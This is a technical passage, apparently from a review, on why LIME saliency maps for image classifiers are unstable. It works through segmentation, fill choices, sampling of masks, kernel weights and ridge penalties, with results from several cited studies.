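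The factor 2 comes from subtraction. Each score is the average response with the region visible minus the average with it hidden. If no response moves by more than 0.05, neither average does, so the score moves by at most 0.10. RISE doesn't subtract anything, so its bound has no factor 2. The factor √d comes from combining the scores. If each of d scores moves by 0.10, the list of scores moves by a Euclidean distance of 0.10 × √d. For an MNIST digit divided into 49 squares of 4 × 4 pixels, that is 0.7.

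The theorem does not cover LIME because LIME's usual kernel is hard to analyse. However, if all samples have equal weight and the regression has no penalty, LIME's coefficients are Banzhaf values.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is often much larger than the actual change. L measures the steepest slope anywhere in the space of possible images, and a given image may be far from that point. For instance, a probability close to 1 hardly changes when the raw scores change slightly. Lin and colleagues tested the bound on a logistic regression with four features, and the largest changes they observed were smaller than the bound.

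It may also be impossible for all the scores to reach their worst case at once. For Shapley and Banzhaf values, raising region 1's score by the full amount requires the response to rise for every mask that keeps region 1, including those that hide region 2. But the response to these last masks must fall to raise region 2's score by the full amount. Occlusion doesn't have this conflict, because the response to the full image can rise while the response to each image with one region missing falls.

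For a classifier that returns probabilities, the bound may not rule anything out. The scores lie between −1 and 1, so even without the theorem, no score can change by more than 2 and the list can't change by more than 2√d. The theorem gives a tighter limit only if L times the image change is below 1, and L is hard to compute for realistic networks.

The bound also applies to the list of scores, whereas the 2018 tests compared pixel maps. If each region contains 16 pixels, the distance between two pixel maps is √16 = 4 times the distance between their lists of scores, so the limit of 0.7 for the digit becomes 2.8.

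LIME by default fills each region with its mean colour, which depends on the picture, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. The argument still works if the regions are fixed, because averaging over the same pixels never increases the distance between two pictures. For example, if a region has two pixels that change by 3 and 4, the change has a length of 5. Their mean changes by 3.5, so filling both pixels with the mean gives a change of length about 4.95.

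Lin and colleagues' guarantee doesn't hold if LIME draws new regions for the altered picture. They don't treat this case, but their proof relies on both masked pictures hiding the same pixels. Suppose noise causes a white pixel to move from region 1 to region 2, and LIME fills hidden regions with black. A mask that hides only region 1 turns the pixel black in the first picture but leaves it white in the second. The masked pictures then differ at that pixel by the full contrast between white and black, even if the noise was a thousand times smaller. The guarantee requires the difference to stay within a constant multiple of the size of the noise, and no constant is large enough for all noise that moves the pixel.

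In their image experiments, Lin and colleagues used a grid to keep the regions fixed. They added noise of length 0.1 to 2 to 100 MNIST test digits and compared networks trained with different amounts of weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and tends to lower L. The scores changed less in networks with more weight decay, both for LIME and for the methods in the theorem. So when the regions are fixed, the sensitivity of LIME's map depends at least partly on the model, and training can reduce it.

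### Comparisons of segmentation methods

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared four segmentation methods on microscope pictures of blood cells. They trained a classifier to detect malaria and chose 100 pictures of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of the parasite. For the 85 that the classifier recognised, they used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between LIME's highest-ranked superpixel and an area marked by hand.

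| Segmentation | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.006 |

Most of the improvement came from tuning quickshift's settings, which raised the overlap by 0.37. Switching from tuned quickshift to compact watershed added another 0.09. But Schallner and colleagues tuned every method except the first to maximise this score, so the figures probably overstate how well the methods would do on new pictures. The score also measures agreement with what people marked, and a classifier may rely on something else. The pictures suited small, regular regions because each had one compact sign of infection. For large, uneven features, Schallner and colleagues expect that compact watershed might do worse and Felzenszwalb might do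 best.

Hryniewska and colleagues tested noise and blame LIME's sensitivity to it largely on the automatic choice of superpixels, whose sizes can become very uneven in a noisy picture. In their tool, LIMEcraft, a user first outlines the object by hand. The tool then divides the inside and the outside separately with k-means, a method that groups similar pixels, so that no superpixel crosses the outline.

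To test their method, Hryniewska and colleagues added Gaussian noise of different strengths to ten MNIST digits. They used k-means in both their method and ordinary LIME, so the main difference between the two was the fixed outline. The maps changed less with the fixed outline under strong noise, but the two methods gave similar results under weak noise. This supports the idea that moving boundaries contribute to the instability, mainly when the noise is strong. However, ten digits are a small sample, and quickshift may react to weak noise differently from k-means. Hryniewska and colleagues also warn that people drawing outlines by hand won't outline a feature they don't expect to matter.

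Large pretrained segmentation models can draw such outlines automatically. DSEG-LIME, which Knab, Marton and Bartelt proposed in 2024, replaces quickshift with such a model, for example Segment Anything, and lets the user choose how finely to divide the objects it finds. Regions that follow whole objects are easier to name and may change less under weak noise than quickshift's divisions of a flat wall, but they don't remove either problem described above. A picture with one object on a plain background may again have only two regions, and the segmentation model can still merge or miss an object when it processes the noisy copy.

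### Fixing and reporting the regions

To compare the maps of two versions of a picture, it is best to divide only the original and use the same regions for both. The LIME package's explanation function accepts a custom segmentation function, so the user can run quickshift once and supply a function that returns the stored regions for either version. This also keeps the number of superpixels the same, so two new explainers with the same `random_state` will use identical masks. The remaining difference between the maps comes from the classifier's responses and, with the default fill, from small changes in the regions' mean colours.

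To test how LIME behaves in ordinary use, researchers can run a second comparison that divides each version of the image into its own regions. Any change in the maps beyond that seen in the first comparison shows how much the segmentation contributes.

The results should include the number of superpixels in each picture, the segmentation method, its settings and the size of the picture. The size of the largest superpixel is also useful, because even in a picture with 70 superpixels, one may contain both the object and most of the background.

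## Hiding regions and reading the model's answers

Once the regions are fixed, LIME learns about the classifier only from its responses to masked pictures. If the responses are all the same, every coefficient is zero, and if they vary only slightly, the coefficients must be small. With a large sample, equal sample weights and no penalty,

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j^2 \le \mathrm{Var}(y)$$

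LIME keeps or hides each superpixel according to a separate fair coin flip. Each flip, recorded as 0 or 1, has a variance of 1/4, so the variance of the surrogate's predictions is a quarter of the sum of its squared coefficients. A least-squares fit can't vary more than the responses it fits. If the responses have a standard deviation of 0.01, the squared coefficients add up to at most 0.0004, so no coefficient can exceed 0.02 in size.

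Responses that vary widely can still produce a useless map. A classifier that returned 1 whenever an even number of superpixels was visible, and 0 otherwise, would get coefficients of zero, because showing any one superpixel doesn't change its response on average. Responses that hardly vary always lead to tiny coefficients, and both the fill and the choice of masks can cause such responses.

### Fills that remove too little

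By default, LIME hides a superpixel by filling it with its mean colour. This is often close to the original, because quickshift groups pixels of similar colour. If every pixel in a patch of sky is the same blue, hiding the patch changes nothing, so its coefficient will be zero apart from sampling error, even if the classifier relies on blue sky to recognise an aeroplane.

A fixed colour has the same problem wherever the image is already that colour. The background of an MNIST digit is black, so neither a black fill nor the mean colour can hide it. A classifier might distinguish a 3 from an 8 by the black gaps on the left of the 3, but LIME could detect this only with a grey or white fill.

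Filling hidden superpixels with their mean colour also removes less detail as the superpixels get smaller. Hiding every superpixel this way turns the picture into a mosaic with one colour per tile. With ten tiles the picture is probably unrecognisable, but with one pixel per tile it would be identical to the original.

*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) compares the two fills on a photograph of an indigo bunting, which a ResNet-50 classified correctly with a probability of 99.49%. When some of the photograph's 84 superpixels were filled with black, the model's responses covered the whole range from low to high. Most responses stayed near the top when the fill was mean colours, so the surrogate had much less variation to fit.

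Blurring is another common fill. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested how well different fills remove an object. They used a segmentation model to find the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, replaced it in four ways, and classified the edited images with an Inception-v3 network.

| What replaces the bird | Photographs still classified correctly |
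|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Background from a generative model | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring left the most information behind. Even with the whole picture blurred, the average probability of the original class across 2,000 photographs was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided blur when they removed small regions to test their maps because, they observe, a good classifier can usually fill in the missing detail from the surroundings and from what remains after the blur.

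The low accuracy with random noise is harder to interpret. The noise may have removed the bird more thoroughly, or it may have disturbed the classifier so much that it could no longer use the rest of the picture.

### Fills that disturb the classifier

Grey and black patches can lower a classifier's output even when they cover nothing important. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a classifier gives a freight car a probability of 0.832. A grey square over part of the car reduces this to 0.391. When LIME greys out superpixels in the background and leaves the car visible, the probability falls to 0.003.

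To see how common this is, Agarwal and Nguyen collected 500 grey-masked samples for each of 200 photographs. The classifier's top label for about 20.5% of these 100,000 samples was jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom). The photographs had many different subjects, so the classifier was evidently responding to the pattern of grey patches. For a photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog, it labelled four of the five samples they show "paper towel". The probability of the correct class was often close to zero whichever parts LIME had hidden.

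Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this effect more systematically in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* and named it missingness bias. They removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared two kinds of classifier. A ResNet-50, a convolutional network, needs a complete rectangular picture, so they painted the patches black. A vision transformer turns each patch into a separate input, called a token, so they could leave out the tokens of the removed patches.

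With half the patches black, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions were already largely unrelated to the picture when a quarter of it was black, and a typical LIME mask hides half. The ResNet's prediction also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, so the loss of important content can't be the main explanation. The transformer usually predicted its original class or a related one.

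Jain and colleagues then ran LIME on the ResNet with 1,000 masks per explanation and eight fill colours: black, white and the six others made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For every pair of colours, they measured how much the highest-ranked patches overlapped. The explanations agreed barely more than randomly generated ones. If each colour also had its own random masks, some of the disagreement would come from the choice of masks, but the result fits the shift in the ResNet's predictions. They fitted LIME to the raw class score, so probabilities flattening out near 0 and 1 can't be the cause.

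Filling the hidden regions with the average colour of the data set, a random colour for each picture or a random colour for each pixel gave results much like black. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise pictures that were blurred all over. Larger patches also reduced the bias. Superpixels did not solve the problem, since hiding 50 of them in pictures with more than 130 still affected the ResNet strongly.

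Changing the classifier was more effective. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet on pictures with half the patches blacked out, it became much less sensitive to black patches, and its LIME explanations identified patches that mattered more than random ones. But explaining a retrained classifier reveals little about the original. Leaving out tokens avoids retraining, although it works only for transformers and requires access to the model's internals, which LIME normally doesn't need. A transformer with blacked-out pixels also did better than the ResNet, though not as well as when tokens were left out. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) likewise finds transformers more robust than convolutional networks to unnatural fills.

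Neither problem always occurs. The bunting photograph gave a good spread of responses with black patches, and Rashid and colleagues also used a ResNet-50. A fill's effect depends on the picture as well as the classifier, so it is worth checking the responses before blaming the surrogate.

### Filling the gaps with generated content

If unnatural patches confuse the classifier, one remedy is to replace them with realistic content from an inpainter, a generative model that fills holes in pictures. Agarwal and Nguyen's LIME-G replaces LIME's grey fill with an inpainter called DeepFill-v1 and leaves the rest of LIME unchanged.

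Agarwal and Nguyen tested both versions on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and 1,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes. For each photograph, they ran the explainer five times, with 500 new masks each time, and compared all ten pairs of maps. Their supplement gives the average rank correlations, where 1 means two maps order the pixels identically.

| Data set and number of superpixels | LIME | LIME-G |
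|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet, 150 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Places365, 50 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Places365, 150 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The fill clearly affected agreement, but the number of superpixels affected it more. Increasing that number from 50 to 150 with the same 500 masks sharply reduced agreement for both LIME and LIME-G. In the kuvasz example, the probability stayed high for generated samples unless the dog's eye was removed, so all five LIME-G maps marked the eye, while the five LIME maps looked random.

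Accuracy improved less. In a test that checks whether a box drawn around the most important part of the map matches the object, the error fell from 28.05% to 26.55%. A second test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures the area under the falling probability curve. That area dropped from 0.136 to 0.117 on ImageNet, but the test sets the removed pixels to a constant value, so the choice of fill can affect this result too. In a third test, which classifies a crop around the most important pixels, the two versions were about equal.

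Ordinary LIME was often more consistent than LIME-G on birds and medium-sized objects. In Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, the probabilities for the generated pictures stayed high whatever LIME-G hid, so the responses were near the top of the range instead of the bottom. A LIME mask usually leaves part of a bird visible, and an inpainter may use that part to restore the rest. The bird in the test above was much easier to remove because the mask covered all of it.

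A few pixels left at the edge of a mask can be enough for an inpainter to restore the hidden object. *Inpainting Insights* shows a photograph in which the mask covered three rose hips, and the inpainter LaMa used such traces to paint them back in. Enlarging the mask removed the traces, and the rose hips disappeared. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with diffusion models, which can rebuild a picture with the same content. This makes it hard to separate the inpainter's effect from the classifier's.

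The evidence on consistency is also mixed. In *Inpainting Insights*, repeated runs of plain LIME agreed with each other more closely than repeated runs of the variants with generated content. This may be because the plain version used mean colours, which disturb a classifier less than grey does.

Generated fills also give noise another way to affect the map. Lin and colleagues analyse a method that averages the response over all plausible contents of the hidden regions, given what is visible. An inpainter approximates this with a single sample. With a fixed fill, the Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the response can change with the visible pixels. With plausible contents, the limit rises to

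$$L + 2BM$$

B is the largest response the model can return, which is 1 for probabilities, and M measures how fast the range of plausible contents changes with the visible pixels. If L is 0.5 and M is 1, the limit is 2.5 instead of 0.5. A small change near the edge of a hole might shift the plausible contents from fur to grass, and the response could then change even though the classifier is insensitive to the noise itself. The limit is only a worst case, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

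### Looking for a neutral fill

More recent work has mostly given up on finding a fill that carries no information. *Back to the Baseline* gave a ResNet images made entirely of common fills, and the network classified some of them with high confidence. The paper also measured how far eleven fills move an image away from normal ones, and found large differences. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) reports the same problem for sound. Each fill produced its own characteristic set of class scores when it replaced an entire recording.

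*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses several fills, including blur, black, white and random noise. A black patch can itself affect the classifier's output, and how much a fill changes the image depends on the object's colour. Filling dark feathers with black changes most pixel values only slightly, whereas filling them with white changes them a lot. If a superpixel matters under all the fills, the result is less likely to come from one colour. If the maps disagree, their average is hard to interpret, because the surrogate was fitted to a different set of images for each fill.

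Realistic fills remain attractive in specialised fields. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists medical studies that use inpainting to remove tumours or replace lesions with healthy tissue. Filling these regions is easier than filling LIME's random masks, because the user knows which object to remove and what should replace it.

### Why most masks hide about half the picture

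LIME's masks can flatten the responses even if the fill works well. The number of superpixels a mask keeps follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. With 72 superpixels, the average is 36 and the standard deviation is about 4. The probability that a random mask hides seven or fewer, about a tenth of the picture at most, is roughly 3.5 × 10⁻¹³. In practice, LIME uses no pictures with so little hidden, except the unmasked original, which the package always includes.

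Adding superpixels makes the masks even more alike in how much of the image they hide. With d superpixels, the standard deviation of the hidden share is 1/(2√d), which is 7.1 percentage points for 50 superpixels and 3.5 for 200.

A classifier might recognise an animal only if at least 80% of the picture is visible. With 50 superpixels, about one mask in 84,000 leaves that much visible, so a run with 1,000 masks will almost certainly return a high response for the original image and low responses for all the others. Weighting the samples can't fix this, because weights only change how much existing samples count.

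A gradual response also gives a weaker signal when the image is divided into more superpixels. Suppose the response rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 with the share of visible superpixels. Its standard deviation over random masks is 0.8/(2√d), where d is the number of superpixels, which gives 0.057 for 50 superpixels and 0.028 for 200. Each coefficient falls from 0.016 to 0.004 because the same total effect is divided among four times as many regions.

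### The hyena experiment

Rashid and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a photograph that a classifier labels "hyena" with a probability of 99.46%. They divided it into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels by reducing quickshift's maximum distance, then ran LIME with 1,000 masks, filling hidden superpixels with mean colours. All their results are averages over ten runs. The last column below is calculated from the binomial distribution.

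| Superpixels | Maximum distance | Share hidden by about 95% of masks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7 | 36–64% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 40–60% |
| 150 | 4.1 | 42–58% |
| 200 | 3.6 | 43–57% |

With 50 superpixels, the model's responses varied enough for LIME to mark a distinct part of the picture. As the number of superpixels grew, the responses varied less, the coefficients became very small and the map lost its contrast. Rashid and colleagues call such explanations "confused".

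They use two measures to describe what happened. The first is range coverage, which compares the spread of the responses with the response to the original picture:

$$RC = \frac{y_{99\%}-y_{1\%}}{f(\xi)}$$

Here y₁% and y₉₉% are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the responses, and f(ξ) is the response to the original picture ξ. If f(ξ) is 0.99 and the middle 98% of the responses lie between 0.02 and 0.07, the range coverage is about 0.05. It would be just as low if they lay between 0.92 and 0.97, so range coverage doesn't distinguish a fill that disturbs the classifier from one that removes too little. For the gradual classifier above, range coverage is about 0.29 with 50 superpixels and 0.15 with 200.

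The second measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of LIME's coefficients divided by their mean:

$$CV = \frac{\sigma_\beta}{\mu_\beta}$$

The coefficients 0.8, 0 and 0 have a CV of 1.41, while three equal coefficients have a CV of 0. A low CV is a good sign of a flat map, but the CV doesn't reliably detect an empty one, because small positive and negative coefficients can cancel in the mean. For example, the coefficients 0.002, −0.002, 0.001 and −0.0005 are all practically zero but have a CV of 12.

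Rashid and colleagues repeated the hyena test on the first 150 photographs of an ImageNet collection, again with four segmentations and ten runs each. Some of these photographs also had both low range coverage and low CV. In the examples they show with 200 superpixels, nearly all the responses were close to zero and the coefficients were almost uniform. In their conference poster, they report that about one in five photographs were severely undersampled.

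### Sampling from every level of hiding

The proposed remedy, stratified sampling, makes every number of visible superpixels equally likely. For each mask, the method draws a number q uniformly between 0 and 1, then keeps each superpixel with probability q. If q is 0.9, for example, the mask hides about a tenth of the picture. With 50 superpixels, each number of visible superpixels from 0 to 50 has a probability of 1/51.

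This would change what LIME estimates, because it now sees far more nearly complete and nearly empty pictures. To avoid that, the method multiplies the sample weight of a mask that keeps i of d superpixels by

$$\frac{(d+1)\binom{d}{i}}{2^d}$$

On the hyena photograph, the new responses covered a wider range. The maps had higher contrast and marked the same spot in all four segmentations. Across the 150 photographs, Rashid and colleagues found better range coverage, a higher average R² and fewer maps with a low CV. Both methods gave similar maps where ordinary sampling had already produced a good spread.

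The correction makes these results harder to explain, because it gives almost no influence to the many masks that the new method draws close to the original picture. With 50 superpixels, it multiplies the weight of a mask that keeps 25 of them by 5.7 and the weight of one that keeps 45 by about 0.0000001. Given enough samples, the new method converges to exactly the same coefficients as ordinary LIME. The rise in range coverage doesn't show otherwise, because that measure doesn't include the weights.

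Unequal weights also reduce the information in the sample. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Leaving aside LIME's usual sample weight, 1,000 stratified masks carry about as much information as 246 ordinary ones with 50 superpixels, and 125 with 200. With 200 superpixels, the surrogate has to estimate 201 numbers, counting the intercept. A fit with so little information per unknown can match the responses closely by chance, which raises R², and its noisier coefficients can raise the CV.

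The hyena maps are unlikely to have agreed on the same spot by chance, so some of the improvement may be real. A comparison with an ordinary LIME run on a very large sample would help settle this, since both methods should approach that run's coefficients. Rashid and colleagues also mention giving all levels of hiding equal influence, which they did not test. That would let the nearly complete pictures affect the fit, but LIME would then be estimating something different.

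### Two simple classifiers

Two artificial classifiers show how quickly the coefficients can disappear. The first returns 1 if all of m particular superpixels are visible, and 0 otherwise. The second returns 1 if at least one of the m is visible. In both cases the fill works perfectly, and LIME uses 1,000 masks with equal sample weights and no penalty.

The first classifier works like Garreau and Mardaoui's detector, so each of the m superpixels has a coefficient of (1/2)^(m−1). This is the probability that the other m − 1 are all visible, which is the only case where hiding the remaining one changes the response.

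The random error in a coefficient depends on how much of the variation the surrogate can't explain. If s is the standard deviation of the unexplained part, the error is about 2s/√n for n masks. With m = 3 and 1000 masks, s is 0.25, so the error is 2 × 0.25/√1000, or 0.016. The coefficient is 0.25, so LIME will find all three superpixels easily.

| Superpixels needed (m) | Coefficient | Random error | Expected responses of 1 |
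|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 125 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.010 | 31 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 |

With m = 10, the error is as large as the coefficient. In about 38% of samples of 1,000 random masks, no mask gets a response of 1 and the map is empty. If exactly one mask gets a response of 1, every superpixel visible in that mask gets a coefficient of roughly 0.002 and every hidden one gets roughly −0.002. With 72 superpixels, about 31 irrelevant ones would have the same positive score as the 10 that matter, and these 31 would change with the random seed.

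The LIME package behaves slightly differently because its first mask leaves the original picture intact, so at least one response is always 1. If that is the only 1, all 72 superpixels get nearly the same small positive coefficient, and the map is both flat and practically empty.

More masks help, but the number required grows quickly with m. When m is large, the ratio of the coefficient to its error is about the square root of the expected number of responses of 1. A coefficient five times as large as its error therefore requires about 25 such responses, or roughly 25,000 masks for m = 10. Each additional superpixel the classifier needs doubles the number of masks.

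The second classifier returns 0 only when all m superpixels are hidden, so almost all its responses are 1 when m is large. Hiding one superpixel matters only if the other m − 1 are also hidden, and the coefficient is again (1/2)^(m−1), with the same random error. LIME therefore gives the same coefficients to a classifier that needs all ten regions and one that needs any one of them. A reader can distinguish the two by their responses, which are almost all 0 in the first case and almost all 1 in the second.

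Range coverage cannot help with this distinction, and it changes abruptly. With m = 6, about 1.6% of the masks give the rarer response, which is enough to affect the 1st or 99th percentile, so range coverage is usually 1. With m = 7, the share drops to 0.8% and range coverage usually falls to 0.

Hiding less of the image makes LIME's coefficients larger when the classifier needs all m superpixels and smaller when any one is enough. If each superpixel is kept with probability p, the coefficients are p^(m−1) in the first case and (1 − p)^(m−1) in the second. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses LIME with 1,200 masks, up to 150 superpixels and p = 0.7. At that value and m = 10, the coefficients are 0.04 and 0.00002, compared with 0.002 for both at p = 0.5. A user who doesn't know how the classifier combines its regions can try more than one value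 of p.

### How other methods handle the same classifiers

Other perturbation-based methods summarise the responses differently, and their maps fail in different cases. The table gives the scores without sampling error. "Relevant" refers to the m superpixels, and "irrelevant" to all others. Every method except RISE gives irrelevant superpixels a score of 0.

| Method | Both of 2 needed | Either of 2 enough | All of 10 needed | Any of 10 enough |
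|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, relevant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Occlusion, relevant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values, relevant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| RISE, relevant | 0.5 | 1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| RISE, irrelevant | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Shapley values fall much more slowly than LIME's coefficients as the number of superpixels involved, m, grows, because they weight every level of hiding equally. One way to calculate a superpixel's Shapley value is to draw q uniformly between 0 and 1, keep each of the other superpixels with probability q, and measure the average effect of adding the one being scored. If all m are needed, adding it changes the model's output with probability q^(m−1), which averages 1/m over all values of q. If any one is enough, the probability is (1 − q)^(m−1), which also averages 1/m. LIME's coefficient comes from the same calculation with q fixed at one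 half.

RISE has a different difficulty, because relevant and irrelevant superpixels can get similar scores. When either of two superpixels is enough, both score 1, while irrelevant superpixels score 0.75 because three quarters of masks leave at least one of the two visible. With ten interchangeable superpixels, the scores are 1 and 0.999, and sampling error can easily hide the difference.

Occlusion gives the clearest map when every region is needed, since hiding any of them reduces the response from 1 to 0. But it can't detect regions that can substitute for each other. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the label "dog", hiding one leaves the response at 1. Both dogs get a score of 0 and the map is empty.

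Now suppose that a little noise makes the second dog unrecognisable to the classifier. The response to the full photograph is still 1, but hiding the first dog now reduces it to 0. The occlusion map changes from empty to binary, with the first dog fully marked and everything else at 0. LIME's coefficients and the Shapley values for the two dogs also change, from 0.5 each to 1 and 0. The occlusion result involves no random masks or moving boundaries. The map changed because the classifier's prediction, though the same as before, now depends only on the first dog, and the new map shows this correctly.

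## Weighting the samples and fitting the linear model

The fit can produce an empty map even when the responses vary widely, depending on the sample weights and the penalty. The fit minimizes the weighted sum of squared errors plus the penalty, so the penalty has more influence when the weights are small.

### How much a ridge penalty removes

Suppose LIME draws its masks with fair coin flips and their sample weights add up to W. Let b be the coefficient that a superpixel would have without a penalty. Moving it from b to β raises the weighted sum of squared errors by about (W/4)(b − β)², since a coin flip has a variance of 1/4, and the penalty adds λβ². The total is smallest at

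$$\beta = \frac{W}{W+4\lambda}\, b$$

With the LIME package's penalty of 1 and 1,000 masks of weight 0.5, W is 500 and a coefficient shrinks by 0.8%, so 0.300 becomes 0.298. With only 50 such masks, W is 25 and the coefficient shrinks by 14%. This fits the reasoning of Garreau and Mardaoui, who leave the penalty out of their theory because the error term grows with the number of masks, whereas the penalty term grows only with the number of superpixels.

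Ridge regression shrinks all the coefficients by roughly the same factor, so their order doesn't change and the display marks the same superpixels. W would have to fall to about 0.04 to shrink a coefficient by 99%.

### The argument that LIME's weights are too small

Tan and colleagues argue that LIME's weights really are that small, and that this is the main reason its maps change with the seed. They give a mask that hides s superpixels the weight

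$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{s}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here s is also the squared Euclidean distance between the mask and the mask of all ones, and σ is the kernel width. At LIME's default width of 0.25, each additional hidden superpixel divides the weight by e¹⁶, or about nine million. For an image with 20 superpixels, the weight is about 10⁻⁷ for a mask that hides one superpixel and about 10⁻⁷⁰ for a mask that hides half of them. Only one random mask in 50,000 hides one superpixel or none.

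With such weights, the random masks have practically no influence, and the penalty determines the coefficients. The one exception is the package's first mask, which leaves the image unmasked and has a weight of 1. Suppose it is the only one that counts, the score is 0.99 and there are 20 superpixels. A surrogate without an intercept, as in Tan and colleagues' equations, then minimises

$$\Big(0.99-\sum_{j=1}^{20}\beta_j\Big)^2+\sum_{j=1}^{20}\beta_j^2$$

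Without an intercept, the solution gives every superpixel a coefficient of 0.99/21, or 0.047, so the map is flat. The package's surrogate has an intercept, which the penalty doesn't affect. The intercept becomes 0.99, all the coefficients become zero, and the map is empty. Neither result depends on what the classifier returns for the masked images.

To test their argument, Tan and colleagues picked 100 ImageNet classes at random and one photograph from each. They explained the predictions of two classifiers, a ResNet18 and a small Swin Transformer, using ten random seeds per photograph. The superpixels stayed the same across seeds, so only the masks changed. For each pair of runs, they computed the Jaccard index between the two sets of 20 superpixels with the largest coefficients.

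At a width of 0.25, LIME's index for the ResNet18 was about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 masks, so two runs shared about 11 of their top 20 superpixels. If an image had 40 superpixels, two random choices of 20 would share 10 on average, so this agreement would be hardly better than chance. R² was also close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, which means the surrogate predicted almost the same response for every mask. The results for the Swin Transformer were similar.

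Tan and colleagues then removed the weights and the penalty separately. With equal weights, LIME became clearly more stable at small kernel widths. Removing only the penalty helped little. When the weights are kept and the width is small, the few masks that hide the fewest superpixels determine the fit, and these masks differ from seed to seed. With 20 superpixels, only about one mask in 800 hides three or fewer.

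### Which distance the package uses

By default, the LIME package measures cosine distance, so it doesn't produce these weights. Cosine distance never exceeds 1, whereas squared Euclidean distance grows with every hidden superpixel. For an image with 20 superpixels and a kernel width of 0.25, the two distances give very different weights.

| Superpixels hidden | Weight in Tan and colleagues' formula | Weight in the package |
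|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0.87 |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.50 |
| 20 | 10⁻¹³⁹ | 0.0003 |

The kernel's formula also differs between papers. A half-hidden image has a cosine distance D of 1 − √0.5, or 0.293. With σ = 0.25, Tan and colleagues' kernel, exp(−D²/σ²), would give it a weight of 0.25. Garreau and Mardaoui divide by 2σ² instead, which gives 0.50. Lin and colleagues divide by σ² but set σ², rather than σ, to 0.25, which gives 0.71.

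The package's code takes the square root of exp(−D²/ν²), where ν is the width. The square root halves the exponent, so Garreau and Mardaoui's version is correct. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries* uses the same expression and passes it to the LIME package's fitting class. The choice of formula matters much less than the choice of distance. With 1,000 half-hidden images, W would be between 250 and 710 under the three versions, and the penalty would remove less than 2% of a coefficient under each.

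The appendix to Tan and colleagues' paper explains the discrepancy. They set the package's distance option to L2 (Euclidean distance) and cite the original LIME paper as recommending it for images. Their experiments therefore show what happens when a user combines Euclidean distance with a width meant for cosine distance. If they kept the package's square root, a half-hidden image with 20 superpixels had a weight of about 10⁻³⁵ instead of 10⁻⁷⁰, which makes no practical difference. Users can easily make this mistake because the LIME package's documentation describes the kernel as a function of Euclidean distances, even though the default distance is cosine.

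The overlap of 0.4 and the near-zero R² therefore don't show what happens in a default run. The same problem may affect another experiment in the paper, which compared six fills, including black, white and the mean colour of each superpixel. The most important superpixels had a Jaccard index below 0.7 across fills, even with more than 2,000 masks. If this experiment used the same distance setting, some of the disagreement probably came from the linear fit rather than the fills.

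### Drawing masks close to the image

Tan and colleagues propose to draw samples near the original image instead of drawing them anywhere and then giving most of them tiny weights. Their framework, GLIME, has several versions. GLIME-Binomial still hides superpixels, but keeps each one with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and gives every mask the same weight. The formula follows from the Euclidean kernel, in which each hidden superpixel multiplies the weight by e^(−1/σ²). Making a superpixel that much less likely to be hidden than kept has the same effect on the average fit. With enough masks, GLIME-Binomial and LIME with Euclidean weights therefore converge to the same coefficients.

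The exact conversion also divides the penalty by the average sample weight. With 20 superpixels and a width of 0.25, this would make the penalty about a million times stronger. The practical gain therefore depends on leaving the penalty at its usual value.

The next table combines Tan and colleagues' top-20 Jaccard indices for GLIME-Binomial with the probability of keeping a superpixel, calculated from the formula.

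| Kernel width | Probability of keeping a superpixel | Agreement with 128 masks | Agreement with 1,024 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.533 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.493 | 0.661 |

Different seeds agree almost perfectly at a width of 0.25, but this doesn't show that the explanation is reliable. With 50 superpixels, there is less than a 1% chance that any of the 1,024 masks hides anything. If the code follows the formula, almost every run sends the classifier the same unmasked image 1,024 times. The results then match across seeds because they contain no information about the superpixels.

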